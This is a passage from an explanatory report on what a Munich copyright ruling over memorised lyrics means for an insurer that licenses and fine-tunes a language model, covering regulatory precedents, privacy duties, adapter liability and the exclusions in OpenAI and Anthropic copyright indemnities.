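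Such orders have precedents, though not for a large language model that leaked its training data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. In January 2025 the Italian privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, after the company said European law did not apply to it. That order concerned the data of people who used the service rather than memorised text, but it shows how quickly a business could lose access to a hosted model. A business that ran DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers could continue using the model.

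### Consequences for a firm that licenses a model

A filter alone may not be enough for a provider to comply with the Munich order. It could stop the chatbot from printing the lyrics, but the court also prohibited the copies inside the models. OpenAI told the court that current research did not make it possible to unlearn particular content. GEMA suggested that OpenAI could buy licences or train on properly deduplicated data, although deduplication made no useful difference in the experiments on Pythia. If the order stands, the provider's safest options are to get a licence, retrain without the lyrics or withdraw the model.

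For the insurer, a filter might occasionally block a harmless answer, and a licence might raise the price. If the provider retrained or withdrew the base model, the insurer would need a new adapter and new tests, with less time to prepare after a withdrawal. Providers also retire models for commercial reasons, sometimes before a court has ruled. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, more than six months before the judgment. The insurer should therefore keep its cleaned training data and test questions, and ask for a notice period in its contract.

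Privacy law also gives the insurer its own duties. If personal data remains in the model, the EDPB expects a firm that deploys a licensed model to assess whether the developer processed that data unlawfully. The firm should check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. The assessment should be more thorough if the deployment creates greater risks for the people in the training data. A provider's declaration that its system complies with data protection law can count in the insurer's favour, but it is not conclusive.

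The insurer is the adapter's developer because it chose the claims files and trained the adapter on them, and it cannot pass that responsibility to the provider. A regulator could order the insurer to erase the adapter even if the licensed base model were lawful.

The insurer's position under copyright law is less clear, because GEMA sued the company that ran both the model and the chatbot. If the insurer stored downloaded weights on a German server, the Munich court's reasoning suggests it would be copying any text memorised in them. If it used an API, it would hold no weights, but its website could still show a protected text to the public. A court might hold the insurer, the provider or both responsible for that output. Mondaq's *AI And Copyright*, written for Danish companies, advises businesses to account for this uncertainty when buying, using and managing AI.

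### What a copyright indemnity covers

Some providers offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them against copyright claims and pay the resulting damages unless an exclusion applies. The indemnity does not change who is liable to the author.

In 2025, OpenAI's terms for business customers covered claims that the output infringed someone's rights. They excluded cases in which the customer or its end users knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or had disabled, ignored or failed to use the relevant filters and safety features. Anthropic's commercial terms of the same period covered authorised use of its service and the resulting output, but excluded claims arising from the customer's own data or modifications, or from uses the customer knew or should have known would infringe.

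Because OpenAI's exclusion mentions end users, it matters who uses a public chatbot. If a stranger bypasses the safeguards on the insurer's website and publishes a novel chapter that the chatbot outputs, OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies even though the insurer did nothing wrong. Anthropic's exclusion refers to what the customer knew, which appears safer for the insurer in that situation, but the requirement of authorised use could lead to a similar dispute.

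Fine-tuning creates another gap. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on an apparently harmless writing task could make a model reproduce books it had previously withheld. The provider might say that the customer had modified the model, and the customer might reply that it had used a fine-tuning service the provider sold. Before it fine-tunes, the insurer should ask the provider for a written answer on this point, and it should keep records showing that it left the provider's filters on.

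Even a broad copyright indemnity would not normally cover a privacy fine imposed on the insurer, the cost of training a new adapter, or the cost of extra telephone staff while the assistant is unavailable. The insurer would have to negotiate separate terms for those losses.
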